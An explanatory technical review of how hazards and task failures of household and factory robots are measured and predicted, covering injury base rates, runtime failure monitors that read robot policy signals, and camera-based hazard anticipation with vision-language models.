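In the United States, employers report amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year. Stationary robots were involved in 54 and mobile robots in 23. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, the data exclude 22 of the 54 states and territories because they run their own programs.

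Compensation claims include milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, an average of 54 a year. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Ohio alone thus averaged about five times as many claims a year as there were accidents in the severe-injury reports, which cover 32 states and territories. The periods overlap only in part, but the contrast shows how much the count depends on how severe an injury must be to be recorded.

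Accidents involving robots are hard to find in the records. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, notes that the coding system for sources of injury has no category exclusively for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. Suresh and colleagues also searched by keyword, found 2,399 possible claims, had three reviewers read each one, and kept fewer than half. The reviewers never saw claims whose descriptions used none of the keywords. Their data also leave out about a third of Ohio's workers, because the state insurer does not cover them.

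Many of the recorded injuries could not have been prevented by a monitor. In the Ohio claims, 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in 19% of the cases. In another 33%, the reviewers could not tell whether it had power, and in 55% they could not tell whether it was in a cage. Of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, 24 involved maintenance. Training data from normal production would include few scenes with a technician inside the cell, and the monitor might not have been running during maintenance.

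The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarizes an OSHA case in four sentences. On the morning of 5 February 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robotic arm struck hard enough to rupture the employee's intestines. The summary helps define a hazard, in this case a person inside a closed cell with an arm that can still move. Because it leaves out how often people had entered that machine before and come out unhurt, it does not help in estimating a base rate.

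These records are also limited to workplaces, mostly factories, so they would not include a child burned by a robot at home. In South Korea, more than 95% of the 369 robot accidents reported between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

### Exposure hours and near misses

A rate is a count divided by exposure, the time during which the event could have happened. Suresh and colleagues counted claims but not robots or hours. They found that yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and suggest that safety standards and better technology helped. That is plausible, particularly if the number of robots grew over the period, but claims could also have fallen because people spent less time near robots. We can't tell which explanation is right from the claims alone.

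The number of false alarms per injury depends on the missing number. Suppose, for illustration, that Ohio's insured employers ran 10,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each. The average of 54 claims a year would then equal one claim per 740,000 robot-hours, or one per 2.7 billion decisions if the monitor made one decision a second. The example monitor would raise more than 200 million false alarms for every injury. With ten times as many robots and the same number of claims, it would raise more than 2 billion.

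Such a figure is a lower bound on the base rate, because most hazards injure nobody. A pot that shatters on an empty kitchen floor, for example, leads to no claim. The rate also depends on which hours are counted. If an arm runs 20 hours a day and people are within reach for only 30 minutes of that, the rate of collisions with people is 40 times higher per shared hour than per running hour. A robot's controller can log running time without extra equipment, but logging shared time requires a sensor that detects people.

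Near-miss logs include events that injury records omit, such as drops that hit nobody, light contacts and emergency stops. These events are more common than injuries, so it takes less time to get a usable estimate of their rate. If a household robot drops 3 objects in 200 hours, the rate is one per 67 hours, or one per 240,000 decisions if the monitor makes one decision a second. Even if the monitor raised only one false alarm per eight hours, about 10% of its alarms for dropped objects would be true. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three events, and another 200 hours could easily bring one drop or six.

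The logs can also miscount hazards. Logs filled in by hand miss events that people don't notice or aren't willing to report. Automatic logs record only what the sensors can measure, and lists of emergency stops include unnecessary ones. A working monitor lowers the count because the hazards it prevents are not recorded. Designers therefore get a more accurate base rate from hours when the monitor cannot intervene, although in a home people have the least protection during those hours.

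### A factory that counted its anomalies

One factory deployment comes closer to what designers need, because its team recorded how many events occurred and over how many operations and hours. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line at the robot maker Neuromeka's factory in Pohang, South Korea. The robot worked without fences for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three pauses for a jam and for missing cables. It produced 108 motors, inserting and soldering three cables on each, and two of these 324 operations failed.

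After the factory run, Kim and colleagues built a monitor for eight kinds of anomaly, only some of which had occurred during the run. They tested it by causing each anomaly on purpose.

| Anomaly | Method of detection | Occurrence in the factory run | Detection rate in later stress tests | Mean time to resume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor of the wrong size | Size of its outline in the image | 0% | 100% | 8 s |
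| Foreign object or badly placed motor | VLM | 0% | 98.3% | 8 s |
| Missing or incorrect cable | Comparison with normal images | 0.6% | 96.7% | 16 s |
| Lighting fault or blocked camera | Image brightness | 0% | 100% | 4 s |
| Insertion ended too early | Repeated check for 0.5 s | 0.6% | 100% | 0 s |
| Cable could not be inserted | Time limit | 0.9% | 100% | 0 s |
| Failed solder joint | Classifier | 0% | 78% | 4–180 s |
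| Solder feeder error | Signal from the feeder | 0.3% | 100% | 310 s |

The occurrence rates correspond to eight events in 324 operations, or about one every 39 minutes. These events are far more frequent than injuries, but none of the eight kinds is in itself dangerous to people. Most are loading mistakes or task failures, so the table shows how to record a base rate but doesn't give one for hazards. A rate of zero also doesn't mean that an anomaly never happens. An anomaly that affects one operation in 110 would be absent from a run of 324 operations about one time in twenty.

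Both failed operations began with a false positive. Each time, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in. The vibration briefly made the cable look fully inserted, so the robot stopped pushing, and the cable settled only partway in. The later monitor accepts an insertion only if it looks complete for an uninterrupted half second. Repeating the check works well here because the error lasts only a moment, unlike steam on a camera.

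The detection rates of 98.3%, 96.7% and 78% may be plain accuracy, the share of all trials that the monitor judged correctly. Kim and colleagues calculated them from 60 trials that mixed normal and anomalous conditions, and they give no separate false-alarm rate. The percentages match 59, 58 and 47 correct answers out of 60.

The difference matters even at these fairly high base rates. Suppose half of the 60 trials for the cable check were normal and both of its errors were false alarms, giving a false-alarm rate of 2 in 30, or 6.7%. If the check ran once per operation, it would have raised about 21 false alarms and 2 true ones in the factory run, a precision of about 9%. At 16 seconds each, the false alarms would have taken only about six minutes in total. If both errors were misses instead, the published figure would still be 96.7%, but the check would have raised no false alarms.

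A separate monitor, which did run in the factory, checked for people. A laser scanner mapped the space around the table, and a network predicted ten times a second which parts of it were occupied. The arms slowed to 70% of their normal speed if something entered an outer zone and stopped if it entered the inner one. At ten predictions a second, the monitor made about 186,000 decisions during the run. If its errors were independent, limiting it to a single false stop would have required a false-alarm rate of about 0.0005%.

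Kim and colleagues do not report the rate their system achieved, but they describe how they tried to reduce false alarms. An early version with hand-written rules produced many in the cluttered cell. A network trained only in simulation also tended to detect obstacles in empty space, partly because the simulation left out cables and tubing. The team then recorded the real cell for 7 minutes and 23 seconds with nobody nearby, labeled all the recordings as free of obstacles, and drew half of each training batch from them.

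To compare the result with a simpler rule, they replayed recordings from the production of ten motors with workers present. Slowing and stopping for people added an estimated 9% to production time. A rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner registered anything within 20 cm of the table added 23%. Both figures include justified stops, so neither gives a false-alarm rate.

The few minutes of recordings were easy to collect because the robot only had to do its normal work in an empty cell. Examples of people in the robot's way were harder to get, so the team simulated them with moving boxes. When hazards are rare, ordinary operation provides plenty of data for reducing false alarms, the error that lowers precision most, but very little for reducing misses.

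## Predicting trouble from the robot's own signals

Examples of hazards and failures are harder to collect than examples of ordinary operation, so designers have to decide what to train a monitor on. They can use only successful attempts, which are plentiful, or they can also collect failed ones. Many recent monitors of both types use signals from inside the robot. The robot's policy already computes a good deal about the scene when choosing each movement, and reading those values takes little extra work.

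### What a monitor can read

A VLA processes its images and instruction through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The last layers turn these activations into an action chunk. While the robot carries the soup, some activations may reflect whether the gripper is closed or how far away the table is. An action chunk contains much less information, but a monitor can read it even if the policy's maker keeps the network's internals secret.

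| Signal | Possible sign of trouble | When it is available | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | A pattern unlike past successes, or like past failures | Before the arm moves | Anything the policy does not represent |
| Action chunks | Successive plans disagree, or commands are unusually large | Before the arm moves | A smooth, confident mistake |
| Force and joint sensors | Torque or grip differs from what the motion should produce | During the motion | Anything the robot has not touched yet |

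Force and joint sensors are the oldest of these sources. A typical collision detector calculates the torque each joint should need for the current motion and compares it with the measured torque. If the arm bumps into the child, the two values diverge within milliseconds, and the arm can stop before it pushes harder. This limits the injury, but the detector responds only after contact. Finger sensors that detect a pot starting to slide give slightly more time. The monitors described below use activations or action chunks instead, because both exist before the arm moves.

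### Training only on successes

A monitor trained only on successful attempts learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the robot departs from it. It can catch failures that nobody thought to record, but it also tends to flag harmless changes, such as a new striped tablecloth. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor meant to avoid those false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble besides unfamiliarity.

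FIPER measures how unfamiliar a scene is using a technique called random network distillation. It takes the policy's embedding of the scene, a list of numbers that condenses the camera images and joint positions, and feeds it to two small networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on scenes from successful attempts, so the two outputs nearly match on familiar scenes and diverge on new ones. The distance between them is the unfamiliarity score.

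The second sign is indecision. The policies in these tests generate chunks partly at random, so FIPER can draw many chunks from the same observation and check how much they scatter. It measures this with entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups. If the training demonstrations passed a jug on either side, half the chunks may go left and half right. Both routes are fine, but a simple measure of spread would be misleadingly high. Suppose FIPER draws ten chunks and sorts the gripper's predicted positions into bins. If five fall in one bin on the left and five in one bin on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the bins are. If all ten fall in different bins, the entropy is 3.3 bits. FIPER repeats this for each direction of movement and each time step in the chunk, and adds up the results.

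Finally, FIPER sums each score over the most recent steps, so that one odd image matters less, and compares the two sums with thresholds calculated from successful attempts. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The tablecloth should raise the unfamiliarity score, but if the policy can still determine where to put the pot, its chunks will agree and FIPER won't raise an alarm.

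Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, after training and calibrating it on 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They altered the scenes to make the policies fail more often. The baselines were four earlier methods:

- PCA-kmeans measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster of familiar ones.
- LogpZO, from a project called FAIL-Detect, estimates how probable the embedding would be in a successful attempt.
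- RND-A applies random network distillation to the actions.
- STAC samples many chunks at each step and measures how much they disagree with the previous step's chunks about the moments that both cover.

| Task | What the team altered | FIPER's balanced accuracy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Franka arm sorts two blocks into boxes | Block sizes, box positions | 66% | 67% (logpZO) |
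| Simulated Franka arm stacks three blocks | Block sizes, target location | 73% | 75% (PCA-kmeans) |
| Simulated pusher moves a T-shaped object | Shape and size of the object | 71% | 71% (STAC) |
| Real Franka arm folds a rope into a pretzel | Starting position and twist of the rope | 85% | 67% (STAC) |
| Real mobile robot pushes a chair | Starting position of the chair | 96% | 92% (logpZO) |
| Average | | 78% | 69% (logpZO) |

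FIPER's lead comes from the two real tasks. On average, it raised its correct alarms 30% of the way through the maximum length of an attempt, compared with 35% for logpZO.

The false-alarm rates are less encouraging. Römer and colleagues also tried a rule that triggers an alarm on either sign alone, and compared several types of threshold. The last column of the table below adds the precision each version would have if one attempt in 100 failed.

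| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Varies during the attempt | 91% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 1.6% |
| Either sign | Varies during the attempt | 100% | 95% | 1.1% |

The 78% average is for the version in the first row, which interrupts about one successful attempt in three. Many of those successes took place in altered scenes, so a kitchen that rarely changes should produce fewer false alarms. Requiring both signs greatly reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses any failure that produces only one. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either sign where failures could endanger people, although this rule triggers an alarm in most successful attempts.

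STAC is one half of a monitor called Sentinel. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that STAC looks for erratic changes in the robot's action samples, while a VLM judges whether the robot is still making progress. The VLM is needed because STAC misses a robot that does the wrong thing without behaving erratically. The same work notes that erratic behavior and stalled progress may not cover every failure.

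Drawing many samples is also slow on a large policy. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten samples instead of one makes two common VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, and the original STAC used 256. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs only one sample. A robot usually executes only the first part of each chunk before planning again, so the method compares the unused part of the old chunk with the start of the new one. A second score measures how far the last layer's activations are from those in the training data, and either score can trigger the alarm. On the VLA π0.5, the method adds about 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond decision.

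In tests on six real tasks and a simulated benchmark, the comparison of plans worked best when a failing robot moved jerkily, and the activation score often worked better when the robot kept repeating the same action. Neither method catches a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans agree and its activations look normal. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the monitor alone around people.

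### Training on failures too

SAFE learns from recorded attempts that a person or the simulator has labeled as successes or failures. It uses the activations in the VLA's last layer to distinguish between the two. At each step, a network of only one or two layers converts the activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers toward 1 throughout failed attempts and toward 0 throughout successful ones. The failure score is their running total. After 20 steps, the total is 2 if every step scores 0.1 and 12 if every step scores 0.6. The monitor raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold that changes during the attempt.

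Longer attempts build up a higher total even when nothing is wrong, so the score partly reflects how much time has passed. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next.

A monitor that reads activations might also work on tasks it wasn't trained on, because failures at different tasks produce similar activations. *SAFE* tests this on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tabletop tasks, with three left out of training, and on SimplerEnv, with one of four tasks left out for each robot. The figures are AUROC on the tasks left out.

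| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, running total | SAFE, LSTM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73% | 72% | 69% (similarity to stored activations) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80% | 84% | 85% (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73% | 71% | 75% (spread of sampled gripper commands) |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 85% | 80% | 75% (logpZO) |
| Average | 78% | 77% | 74% (similarity to stored activations) |

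The alternative to SAFE that performs best on average stores activations from successful and failed attempts and checks which group the current activations resemble more. It needs no trained network, and SAFE beats it by only four points, so much of the benefit seems to come from the activations and failure labels, and less from the network. SAFE's main practical advantage over methods that draw several samples is speed, since it adds less than a millisecond per decision.

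The researchers also ran a VLA on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. SAFE again did better than the alternatives. But in two of the failed attempts they show, one alarm came after the policy had frozen and the other after an object had slipped out of the gripper.

Training on failures also requires collecting them, here 390 on a real robot. A laboratory can collect that many harmless failures, such as dropped plastic cups, but not that many collisions with a child. A monitor trained this way also recognizes the failures it was shown much better than others. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE on a real xArm 6 arm handling cubes. SAFE's balanced accuracy was 99% on tasks from its training data and 80% on new ones.

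Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect in *ActProbe* that activations mix the robot's behavior with the appearance of the scene, which makes what a monitor learns harder to transfer, so their monitor reads only the actions. For each chunk of actions, it calculates how much the new plan differs from the previous one and how large the commands are. It passes these two numbers and the elapsed time to a small network trained on successful and failed attempts. Using only the first quarter of each attempt, it reached an average AUROC of 74% on new simulated tasks, compared with 65% for SAFE.

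The advantage did not carry over well to a real robot. Huang and colleagues moved their monitor, without retraining, from a simulated arm to a Unitree G1-D humanoid and ran 24 attempts at picking up a pear or a milk carton. They counted a verdict as correct if the monitor raised an alarm in a failed attempt or stayed silent in a successful one. Their monitor was right 11 times, SAFE 5 times and a single-sample version of STAC once. All three did worse than the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, because one of those rules must be right in at least 12 of 24 attempts.

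### Finding the moment a failure begins

When the robot carries the pot well for ten seconds and then drops it, SAFE's training labels all ten seconds as failure. These labels mix normal behavior with trouble, and a monitor trained on them may raise its alarm at the wrong time. Three papers from 2026 deal with this problem in different ways.

For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through 500 simulated attempts for each of three VLAs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they also marked when it recovered, so even a successful attempt can contain steps labeled as failure. Labeling this way is slow, but their monitor needs it for only 15% of the attempts from its training tasks. The monitor first learns from rough automatic labels that mark large commands and disagreement between plans as trouble. A person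 then labels the attempts the monitor is least certain about.

On new tasks, the method's AUROC for individual steps was 91% with π0, compared with 77% for the better version of SAFE. With π0-FAST it led SAFE by only about four points, and with OpenVLA it did slightly worse. At its most accurate setting, the method raised alarms, on average, somewhat earlier than the marked start of the failure.

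The automatic labels worked poorly on their own. With π0, a monitor trained only on them had an average AUROC of about 34% for individual steps, well below the 50% of random scores, so it tended to rate normal steps as more suspicious than failing ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same grasp, with plans that are consistent with each other. According to Ma and colleagues, π0-FAST more often swings its arm about and OpenVLA tends to stall. A rule that treats erratic motion as a sign of trouble can therefore work for one policy but mislead for another.

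Park and colleagues train their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, without any step labels, using two requirements instead. First, the highest score in a failed attempt must exceed the highest score in a successful one, which lets the monitor find the suspicious moment by itself. Second, within each failed attempt, the average score after the sharpest rise must be clearly higher than the average before it. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the sharpest rise comes at the fourth step, and the averages are 0.13 before it and 0.75 from then on.

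On new LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for SAFE. On the real xArm 6, it reached 91% on new cube tasks and 97% on new kitchen tasks. FIPER's entropy score, used without its unfamiliarity score, reached only about 60% with either policy in simulation. Park and colleagues calculated all these figures at thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful attempts, which is far too many for a household.

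*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a monitor that adds an explanation to its alarms. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's activations as a combination of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once (about 50 of 16,384 for OpenVLA). The researchers give a pattern a name such as "bowl grasped" only if that description is true at least 90% of the times the pattern fires, and they check the name again on new attempts. The monitor tracks how long each named pattern stays active and how often it switches on and off. It can then report, for instance, that the pattern for closing the gripper became active before the pattern for the bowl being within reach.

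In simulation with π0.5, MIND caught 99% of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successful attempts. The same kind of monitor using raw activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the raw-activation monitor.

Those alarms are prompt, but most sound only once the failure has begun. With OpenVLA, 7 to 21% of the alarms from MIND's combined version came before that point, compared with 29 to 38% for the raw activations on two of the three groups of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues count the lower share in MIND's favor, because an alarm that sounds before anything has gone wrong may be a reaction to some irrelevant difference between attempts. That concern is fair, but detecting failures after they begin is good enough for a hazard monitor only if the harm comes some time after the first mistake.

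The tests on a real Franka arm with a robotic hand were small. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, and the monitor detected 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm in the 8 successful attempts. In a cup-stacking task, the monitor detected 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm in 8 successes. It detected all six failures in which the robot stacked the first cup correctly but failed on the second. It missed all four failures on the first cup, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognize.

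One false alarm in 8 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53% (95% interval). If one attempt in 100 failed and the monitor caught 8 of every 11 failures, its precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. These counts come from the best-performing of several versions of the monitor. The main version had an AUROC of 70% on the stove task and 60% on the cups, and neither result was clearly better than chance.

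The operator's caution may have made the monitor's task harder. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in those attempts showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, where nobody intervened, the share was about 65%. Stopping the robot quickly prevents damage, but it also leaves a monitor with shorter recordings of failure to learn from.

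### Task failure is not danger

Nearly all of these studies score a monitor on whether it predicts that the robot will fail at its task. Suppose the robot carries the soup smoothly over the child's head and sets it down on the table. The child plays in the same spot every evening, so the scene is familiar. The attempt is a success, so the sampled chunks agree and the activations resemble those of earlier successes. By the standard of their own tests, FIPER and SAFE would both be right not to raise an alarm. If the robot instead stops in front of an empty table and never puts the pot down, both should raise an alarm, although nobody is in danger.

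Shan and colleagues recorded 80 runs without a monitor. Of the 22 hazardous runs, at least 5 ended in success. Even a monitor that detected every failure and raised no other alarms would have missed those, so it could have caught at most 77% of the hazardous runs, and fewer if some of the failures were harmless.

False alarms are an even bigger problem. Figure's humanoids failed in 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, so a perfect failure monitor would raise an alarm in 440 of 1,000 such attempts. If one of the 1,000 attempts contained a hazard, at most one of the 440 alarms would warn of it.

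Training only on successes does not avoid the problem, because some successes may be dangerous. FIPER used 50 successful attempts for each simulated task. If successes were hazardous as often as in the runs of Shan and colleagues, about four of those 50 would be hazardous.

Failure monitors can still catch some hazards. A dropped pot is both a failure and a hazard, and an arm that swings erratically is dangerous to anyone nearby. Reading activations takes little compute, so it makes sense to run such a monitor alongside others, as long as nobody treats the share of failures it detects as the share of hazards it would detect.

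A more ambitious approach would keep the methods and change the labels. The frame-by-frame labels in *FailureSpot* are the closest to what this would require, since they can mark trouble inside a successful attempt. But Ma and colleagues define trouble as a lack of progress toward the goal, so a robot that swings a knife past someone's hand while making good progress would count as normal. Annotators could instead mark the first frame of a physical hazard, probably in simulation, where nobody can get hurt.

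Even with those labels, the activations might not contain the necessary information. Ahmed and colleagues found that the part of π0.5 that generates its actions did not represent the stages that distinguish types of failure in a way that a simple monitor could read. A policy trained on demonstrations in empty kitchens is even less likely to represent the position of a child's hand. If it doesn't, a monitor that reads only its activations can't warn that the pot is about to hit her.

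## Predicting hazards from camera video

A camera in the kitchen records a child's hand even if the robot's policy doesn't react to it. A video monitor can run as a separate program with its own view of the room, without access to the policy's internals. But it has to detect the danger in frames that mostly show an ordinary kitchen, early enough for the robot to respond.

### Predicting the next frame

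Researchers first developed monitors that predict video frames for use with surveillance cameras. They could not film every kind of accident or crime in advance, so they trained networks on normal footage only. Each network predicts the next frame from the last few. A program then compares the prediction with the real frame pixel by pixel and uses the error as an anomaly score.

Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel of kitchen floor. If the floor stays empty, the real value might be 0.52. Some of these methods add the squared error to the absolute error, which here gives 0.02. If a child's dark shoe lands there instead and the real value is 0.10, the sum is 0.56.

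Comparing a predicted frame with the real one works only once the real frame exists, so it can detect anomalies but not anticipate them. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, treated anticipation as a separate task and proposed a method for it. One network predicts several future frames. A second network runs backward, using those predictions and some real frames to reconstruct a frame the camera has already recorded. If the predictions are wrong, the reconstruction should be wrong too, and the program can measure that error immediately.

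Their benchmark, NWPU Campus, contains 16 hours of video from 43 outdoor places on a university campus. The training videos show only normal events, and the test videos include 28 kinds of anomaly, mostly acted by volunteers. The method's AUROC was 65.8% for predicting anomalies within the next half second and 64.0% within the next three seconds. Four volunteers who did the three-second task averaged 90.4%.

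Even 64% may overstate how well the method anticipates anomalies. A moment counts as positive if an anomaly occurs at any time in the next three seconds, including one already under way. The test videos with anomalies contain about 21 seconds of abnormal footage each. If each has one continuous anomaly, only about one positive moment in eight comes before the anomaly starts, and a monitor could get most of its score by detecting anomalies already under way. That may be why the score hardly falls as the prediction horizon grows.

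The list of anomalies mixes dangerous behavior, such as jaywalking and fights, with things that are only unusual, such as dogs, walking across a lawn and taking photographs in a restricted area. An older benchmark, ShanghaiTech, treats bicycles and strollers as anomalies. Cao and colleagues gave their network an image of the background so that it could learn that cycling is normal on a road but not on a footpath. This raised its detection AUROC from 65.8% to 68.2%. The network still learns only what is customary in each place, so it can miss a hazard that is common there. Detection is also harder with a camera on a moving robot, because the whole picture changes whenever the robot turns.

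### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM might do better because its training data contain a lot about what hurts people. It may have learned that hot soup burns and that toddlers grab things, even if nobody has recorded an accident in this kitchen. Developers can also describe the hazards they care about in the prompt.

Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tried a simple version of camera-based hazard prediction on a small patrol robot. The robot took a picture every five seconds. One model generated a caption, and another program summarized which parts of the image stood out. A language model then used these two texts alone to classify the scene as "hazardous", "conflict" or "clear".

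The system was right in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2%. A separate test on 196 images is more informative because it gave separate results for the two kinds of error. The system caught 82 of 97 hazards (85%) and raised false alarms on 20 of 99 safe images (20%). At these rates, if one image in 1,000 showed a hazard, about 0.4% of the alarms would be true, and the robot would raise about 145 false alarms an hour. The tests along the robot's route were also easy, since the hazards were large printed pictures that filled much of its view. An answer took 6 seconds on average and 25 at worst. Even so, 22 of the 30 people in the user study said the anomaly detection made them feel safer.

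*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on actual video. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is based on hospital notes about injuries treated in American emergency rooms. A language model turned these notes into scenarios, and the video generator Veo 3 turned the scenarios into clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Five people labeled each clip, and the researchers kept 287 on which the labelers mostly agreed. An injury could realistically happen in 94 of these clips, and the other 193 are safe but potentially confusing.

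GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 recognized the type of injury risk in written scenarios 92% of the time on average. On video, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5, 27 for Claude Opus 4.1, and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could evidently identify a situation as dangerous when it was described in text, but they often failed to recognize it in video.

Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the human labels. At 2.6 m/s, the closing speed of the robot and pedestrian in the earlier braking example, 0.75 seconds is about 2 meters. The task is easier than a monitor's job because the prompt states that an injury happened and the model answers in hindsight. The benchmark uses plain accuracy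 to score the yes-or-no question of whether a clip contains a realistic injury risk, so a model that always answered "no" would score 67%.

### Warning while the video runs

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real task by limiting models to past and current frames and by including safe videos. The benchmark has 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing dangerous happens. Each accident video has two time marks. The risk start is the first frame in which a warning would be justified, and the accident mark is the first frame of the accident. In one example, a baby starts to climb the rail of a crib and falls about 8 seconds later.

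Every 0.3 seconds, the model receives the last 3 seconds of video and its own short summary of what came before. It outputs whether to warn now, why, and what to do. The test continues after the first warning, so the model can warn many times in one video.

These warnings are scored on four measures, each stricter than the last. Suppose a child starts climbing onto a chair by the stove at 10 seconds and falls at 18 seconds. If a warning must come at least one second before the fall, it is useful between 10 and 17 seconds. A model that warns at 6 and 12 seconds passes the first two measures but fails the third, because its first warning came too early. A model that first warns at 12 seconds, but about an open drawer, passes the third measure but fails the fourth, because it identifies the wrong hazard.

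The table pools the results that Zhao and colleagues give for each type of video, for five of the 13 models they tested in spring 2026.

| Share of videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning at least 1 s before the accident | 94% | 80% | 49% | 35% | 17% |
| Any warning in the useful period | 81% | 75% | 35% | 33% | 16% |
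| First warning in the useful period | 31% | 28% | 19% | 19% | 11% |
| First warning also names the right hazard | 20% | 14% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| Safe videos with at least one false alarm | 83% | 47% | 31% | 27% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models on the strictest measure, at 20.0%. It warned before 94% of accidents, but it also warned in 83% of the safe videos, so a warning from it multiplies the odds of an accident by only 1.1. A warning from Claude Opus 4.7 multiplies them by 1.7. Comparing the accident videos with the safe ones is a little unfair to the models, because the safe videos are longer (a median of 35 seconds, compared with 15) and leave more time for a false alarm.

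Across the 13 models, the correlation between the strictest score and the false-alarm rate was 0.64. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in their threshold for warning. The data support a weaker version of this claim, because a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation, and with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.14 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude Opus 4.7 on the strictest score with far fewer false alarms, so some models do balance the two better than others.

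The timing of the first warnings is better evidence for their view. The models that warned most readily missed fewer accidents, but most of their additional first warnings came before the annotated start of the risk. Some of these early warnings may have been reasonable, because annotators who were unsure when a risk began chose the later frame.

### Home scenes and driving scenes

The models did much better in homes than on roads. On footage from home and surveillance cameras, Claude Opus 4.7 placed its first warning correctly in 56% of the accident videos and raised false alarms in 23% of the safe ones. On dashcam footage from a single source, the figures were 6% and 82%. It gave an average of 39 warnings per safe dashcam clip, warning in about a third of the windows it received.

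Zhao and colleagues suggest that home accidents tend to look unusual from the start, with open flames or a stranger at 2:30 in the morning, whereas the seconds before a car crash look like ordinary traffic. If so, the models may partly be detecting anomalies, as the frame-prediction networks do. A robot carrying soup past a child is more like the driving case, because the safe and dangerous versions differ mainly in where the robot and the child are heading.

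Even the better result is far from usable. The 154 safe home and surveillance clips total about two hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised false alarms in 35 of them. Even counting only one burst of false alarms per clip, that is 17 bursts an hour. For the household robot in the earlier example, which drops something every 67 hours, that is more than 1,100 bursts for each dropped object.

Speed is the other obstacle. When the first warning did fall between the risk start and the accident, it came a median of 1.7 seconds before the accident. This figure excludes the time the model took to answer. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, typically took 3.5 seconds, so a warning with that median lead time would arrive 1.8 seconds after the accident. Two small Qwen models running on the researchers' own graphics processor took over 100 seconds per answer. Slow models could still help with hazards that develop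 gradually, such as those in the smart-home videos, where the median time from risk start to accident is 12 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that watching one camera for a day with Claude Opus 4.7, at one answer every 3 seconds, would cost up to $12,000, or about 42 cents per answer. At the rate used in the test, the daily cost would be ten times as high. Open-weight models would cost $49 to $109 a day at the lower rate.

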